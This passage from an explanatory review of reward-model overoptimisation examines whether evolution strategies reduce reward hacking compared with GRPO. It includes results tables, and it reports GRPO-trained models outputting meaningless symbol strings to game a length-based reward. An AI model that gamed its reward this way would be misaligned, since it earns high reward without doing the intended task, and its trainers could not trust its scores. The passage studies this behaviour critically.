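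In their experiments, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, found the best gold score over values of n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these best scores, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M.

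A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The larger proxies fitted √ln M significantly better when the labels contained no noise. The pattern was similar when random noise changed about a third of the labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with sampling that weights responses exponentially by predicted reward.

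If a reward model's predictions equalled the average true reward given the data, the expected true reward could level off but not fall as optimisation chose responses with higher predictions. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so their reward model's predictions must have been too high for the responses that optimisation selected.

### Reward hacking under evolution strategies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward's designers intended. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to give shorter answers. The reward was

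R = −|length of the answer − length of a short correct answer|.

This is a hand-written rule, not a learned reward model. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the reference answer is "Red", but any three characters would earn the same reward.

Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with the reinforcement learning method GRPO, using four runs per setting. The next table shows the average reward (apparently rescaled, with higher being better) and the KL divergence from the original model. GRPO's penalty weight controls how strongly training discourages that divergence.

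| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, penalty weight 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
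| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty was weak or absent. The evolution strategy did not, even though it had no penalty, and its results varied much less between runs.

The experiment is too small to show how large the difference is. Qiu and colleagues do not say how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, and they left the hacked models out of the averages. The two evolution strategy settings in the table cover eight runs. Even if 31% of such runs hacked the reward, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in eight.

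One of two explanations Qiu and colleagues suggest is that an evolution strategy improves the average reward of a group of nearby models, and a model that hacks the reward is unlikely to have neighbours that score equally high. As in the two-peak example, this works only if the false peaks are narrow. It also requires σ to be large enough for smoothing to matter with billions of parameters, and researchers disagree about whether it is.

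The other explanation is that the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO samples each token at random, so it can produce a meaningless symbol by chance and then reinforce it. The evolution strategy changes the weights at random, but each changed model always outputs its most likely next token, so a meaningless symbol earns a reward only if it becomes some model's most likely token. This could reduce hacking even without smoothing, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Qiu and colleagues call the smoothing account a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

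The 2026 conference version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still claims "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking". There appears to be no published replication of the hacking test, and results for a length rule may not carry over to a learned reward model. A stronger test would be to train models with both methods on the same learned reward model and compare the models' gold scores at equal proxy scores, as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

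Later work disputes a related finding, that evolution strategies keep a model close to its original behaviour. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL divergence kept growing during training with an evolution strategy, while performance on an earlier task fell. This did not happen with GRPO, which the paper attributes to GRPO's explicit KL penalty. The evolution strategy also moved the weights several orders of magnitude further than GRPO did. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the forgetting experiments used small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

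*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the weights move much further than under GRPO, but that the models generally keep their performance on other tasks. Dailey and colleagues' analysis helps explain how both can be true. For a 7-billion-parameter model and a population of 30, they estimate that the random part of each update is about 15,000 times as large as the useful part. Most of the movement is therefore in directions that have little effect on the reward, so distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed.
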